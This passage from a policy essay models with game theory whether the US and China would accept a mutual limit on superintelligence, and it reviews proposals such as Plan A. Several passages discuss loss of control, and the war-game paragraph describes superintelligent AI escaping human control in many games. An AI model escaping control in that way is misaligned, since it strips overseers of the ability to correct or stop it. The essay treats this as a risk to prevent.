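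The result depends heavily on what a country gets by racing alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, each side would hold back only if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to do the same. If it were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the other side did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give racing alone a low value because of the three dangers, but someone who expects to win safely would give it a much higher value.

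A government could take the danger seriously and still race. Suppose Washington thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the US doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It will build, because 10% is less than 20%. But if inspections cut the chance that China would build it to 5%, Washington would do better to stop. The Lowy Institute article is right that fear of defeat can outweigh fear of extinction, but this leads to a race only if each government expects the other to keep going.

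A mutual limit would be much easier to check if governments could tell superintelligence projects from ordinary AI. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because such a project would need the very largest data centers, and no economy would yet depend on superintelligence. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips. Another obstacle is that labs develop frontier models to sell, so both countries would have to restrict some of their most valuable companies well before anybody built a superintelligence.

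### Does "later" imply "now"?

Another inequality can test whether a China that would sign the later deal would also accept a mutual limit today. China prefers the limit if

**−k > fW − (1 − f)D − rL**

The left side is what the limit is worth to Beijing, and the right side is what racing is worth.

- k is the expected cost to China of American cheating.
- f is the chance that China reaches superintelligence first.
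- W is the worth of being first.
- D is the loss to China if America is first.
- rL is again Beijing's concern about catastrophe, but r now counts the risk that the race adds.

These numbers are again illustrative, but they are not comparable with the earlier ones for the later deal, because zero now means that both countries keep to the limit and neither builds superintelligence. Suppose that China has an even chance of being first, that winning is worth 100 to it and losing is worth -100, and that the risk of American cheating lowers the expected value of an agreement by 10.

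| Change to the example | Racing | Mutual limit | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −10 | Races |
| Beijing's concern is worth 20 (rL = 20) | −20 | −10 | Accepts the limit |
| Losing costs 130 | −15 | −10 | Accepts the limit |
| China's chance of being first falls to 0.4 | −20 | −10 | Accepts the limit |

In the first row, an indifferent China that thinks the race is even refuses the limit. The same government might accept the later deal after falling far behind, when it had little chance of winning and America was offering it something in return. China's willingness to agree later therefore doesn't imply that it would agree now. An early limit can depend more on Beijing's concern about AI than the later deal would, so it is harder to reach if Beijing really is indifferent.

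The third row is an exception. If Beijing fears losing more than it values winning, it can prefer the limit even if it isn't worried about catastrophe. This seems plausible for a government that cares most about staying in power. The Party already rules China. Superintelligence could give it more power abroad, but an American victory might end its rule.

The last row is a bigger problem for people who want to wait. With the original numbers, an indifferent China accepts a mutual limit once its chance of being first falls below 45%. China has never led in AI, so an outsider might well put its chance below 45% already. If Beijing shared that estimate, it should want a limit now, and Washington would be the one refusing.

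The United States faces the same choice with the odds reversed. When China's chance of winning is 40%, America's is 60%, so racing is worth 0.6 × 100 minus 0.4 × 100, or 20, to Washington before counting any danger. If Washington expected the same loss from Chinese cheating, it would accept the limit only if it weighed the danger at more than 30. At even odds, each side would have to weigh it at only a little more than 10. A growing American lead therefore makes China more willing to accept a mutual limit and the United States less willing, so it is easiest to satisfy both when neither side is favored to win.

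The model also shows why Tegmark's plan requires such a strong belief in the danger. If China stopped while America carried on, China would lose 100. With even odds, it would stop only if it valued avoiding the danger added by its own racing at more than 100, ten times the threshold for a mutual limit.

Whether Beijing would accept the limit depends as much on its trust in the United States as on its concern. A k of 10 could represent a 10% chance that the United States wins by cheating. If Beijing thought the chance was 25%, k would be 25, and Beijing would have to be two and a half times as concerned to accept the limit.

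### Proposals for an early agreement

The most detailed plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and known as Plan A. The nonprofit, led by forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

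In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the main steps. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and put nearly all of them in data centers that both sides could inspect. They would then advance AI at the same pace under a shared, rising limit on its capabilities, pausing in the mid-2030s when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret program using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

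Each side would also be able to destroy the other's new computing power if the agreement collapsed. Otherwise, the chips that the two countries had built during the slowdown would make a renewed race much faster than the original one. Kokotajlo described two ways to do this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July. Each country could control the licenses that keep the other's chips working, much as suppliers would in Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal. Or the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's data centers without attacking the other's home territory.

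China could have reason to accept Plan A even if it didn't fear AI. Alexander writes that China would share some American worries about the speed of change, but would also be losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". Aschenbrenner expects China to settle for much the same reason, but he would offer it second place rather than a tie.

Kokotajlo does not think Beijing would agree today. He told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. They might change their minds after more incidents like July's attack on Hugging Face, or if they realized that America's advantage in computing power would keep it ahead until superintelligence arrived. He thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to end up wanting a deal, because a country in the lead tends to think things are going fine. The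 project puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%.

A critique on the forum LessWrong, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, questions whether China will ever feel so far behind. China leads the United States in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other technologies, so an eight-month gap in AI might not persuade it to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but a deal requires both countries to want it at the same time.

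The critique also objects that Plan A gives the two governments a way to destroy each other's computing power but no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, American regulators want to ban a Chinese method that lets AI learn on the job, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi gives in. China might refuse to give an unpredictable American president so much power over its economy. Washington might worry that China would deliberately trigger the destruction if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did.

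Friedman asks in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* why either government would keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power changed. This is a less severe version of the commitment problem in the later deal, because under Plan A China would keep its AI industry and could retaliate if the United States cheated.

Brundage and Werner (April 2025) made a less elaborate proposal in *America First Meets Safety First*. They think China will inevitably build very powerful AI, even if it stays behind, because it has excellent engineers and export controls can only delay its access to computing power. So they want the United States to keep competing while it negotiates guardrails against catastrophic harm with China. The two countries would probably verify these guardrails by tracking the use of computing power.

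Brundage and Werner's proposal depends on Washington convincing Beijing that it will not use AI to destabilize the Party's rule. That reassurance would give Chinese leaders "breathing room" to take precautions. Brundage and Werner assume that these leaders have some concern about AI but will ignore that concern if they feel threatened. Acting on Amodei's hope of using AI to weaken autocracies from within would undermine this approach.

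They also wanted to move before Beijing fully mobilized its industry. China can build power plants much faster than the United States, and they thought it could rush to build a data center of 5 or 10 gigawatts if it came to see AI as a matter of the Party's survival.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes something much more limited. Technical experts from both countries would regularly exchange methods for testing models and preventing accidents, and neither side would make concessions. The plan leaves out export controls and any pressure on China to restrict its open models. It assumes only that Beijing wants to avoid some of the same accidents as Washington. This should be the easiest plan to start, but both countries could follow it faithfully and still race to superintelligence.

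| Proposal | What the two countries would do | What it assumes about Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Each bans AI that it might not control | It believes in the danger |
| Plan A | Slow down together under mutual inspection | It knows it is losing, or comes to fear AI |
| Brundage and Werner | Keep competing, with verified guardrails | It will take precautions if it feels secure |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Exchange safety methods | It wants to avoid accidents |

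Others have appealed to Trump's liking for deals. In July 2025, RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* urged him to prevent a superintelligence race through direct talks with China. The Townhall column made a similar appeal in May 2026. Goldstein and Salib also want a mutual deal, backed by the threat of throttling they propose.

### The case for waiting

Anthropic and Noahpinion argue that waiting could give the United States more leverage. Chris McGuire, the former Biden administration official who doubts that China is willing to make safety commitments, wants the United States to keep the largest possible lead and still negotiate. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he favors agreements that would constrain China's AI development and also put "modest constraints" on American AI.

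McGuire's position is consistent, and the model supports part of it, since a larger US lead makes China more eager for a limit. But a larger lead also reduces what Washington will offer. If Washington insists on better terms each time its position improves, the two sides may never reach an agreement.

Better evidence of danger could also make both governments more willing to act. A serious accident might provide the proof that Amodei found lacking in 2025. Alarmed governments can change course quickly. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration went from opposing AI regulation to ordering the export controls that shut down Fable 5.

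His team has also run about 100 war games in which players act out an AI crisis. In many of them, the United States and China agreed to shut down AI development, but usually only after a superintelligent AI had escaped human control. The results of war games depend on the people who design them, so this is weak evidence about real governments. But the games illustrate the risk of waiting for proof, which may come only after the loss of control that an agreement was needed to prevent.

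The most practical reason to wait is that nobody can yet verify compliance with a strict limit. Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists essential inspection work that is behind schedule or not yet started. Alexander expects the verification technology to take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, so on that timetable researchers would need to start almost immediately. Noahpinion recommends speeding up this work. 80,000 Hours estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center. The US government could pay for it without slowing any American lab or asking China for anything.

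Verification can also get harder over time, because dangerous projects will need less equipment. Astral Codex Ten warns that an agreement between distrustful countries becomes impossible once a university-sized computer is enough for such a project. Smuggling also makes verification harder. Kokotajlo thinks export controls have probably made cooperation less likely, partly because Beijing may not know where all its smuggled chips are, so it might be unable to prove that it had no secret project even if it wanted to. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

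Fear of hidden projects is also a weaker objection to an early agreement than it appears. Kokotajlo argues that if a secret program with a tiny share of China's chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the big American labs could probably do it in a few months. People who think cheating would be that easy should therefore expect a race without an agreement to be extremely fast and dangerous. This won't persuade a government that is indifferent to the danger, but it should matter to Americans who say they are racing to keep AI safe.

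China's trust in the United States could fall while Washington waits. Brundage and Werner worry that if Beijing saw American AI as a threat to the Party's survival, it might cut corners on safety, invade Taiwan sooner or even start a war. A tougher American policy could give Washington more leverage but also make Beijing less willing to believe American promises.

The leading country could also discover that it cannot safely continue. Suppose the United States has a 12-month lead and learns that it needs three years to make its next system controllable. It could stop for a year, but after that it would need China to stop too. China would see how much the United States needed an agreement and could demand much better terms. Kokotajlo thinks such safety work will probably take more than a year, and that human researchers without AI help might not finish it in ten. If he is right, no plausible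 lead would be long enough, and the United States would need an agreement before building superintelligence.

The US lead may also never become decisive. If Brundage and Werner are right that export controls only delay China, China might never accept that it has lost, and the United States would have spent the years when it was ahead waiting for China to do so.

An agreement can also come too soon. Arms control agreements often break down, and Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a limit on AI were likely to last ten years, signing it long before superintelligence was possible would waste some of those years. This would have been a better reason to wait in 2016 than it is now, when Kokotajlo and others expect superintelligence within a few years.

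The United States could keep developing AI while offering China a mutual limit that would take effect only once both sides could verify it. If China refused, the United States would still have its lead and would know more about what China wanted. China might drag out the talks to gain time, but this would help it only if American labs slowed down in the meantime. The larger risk for the United States is that China might accept, because the United States would then have to stop while it was ahead.

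Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should have started by regulating its own companies. For example, it could require them to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, instead of the roughly even split he estimates today. He guesses that this would slow American progress by 25% to 50%. He expects China to catch up only a little, since its labs copy so much from American ones. Nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on copying, so the United States would be risking part of its lead. But if the United States had already slowed down, Beijing would have a harder time dismissing its request for restraint.
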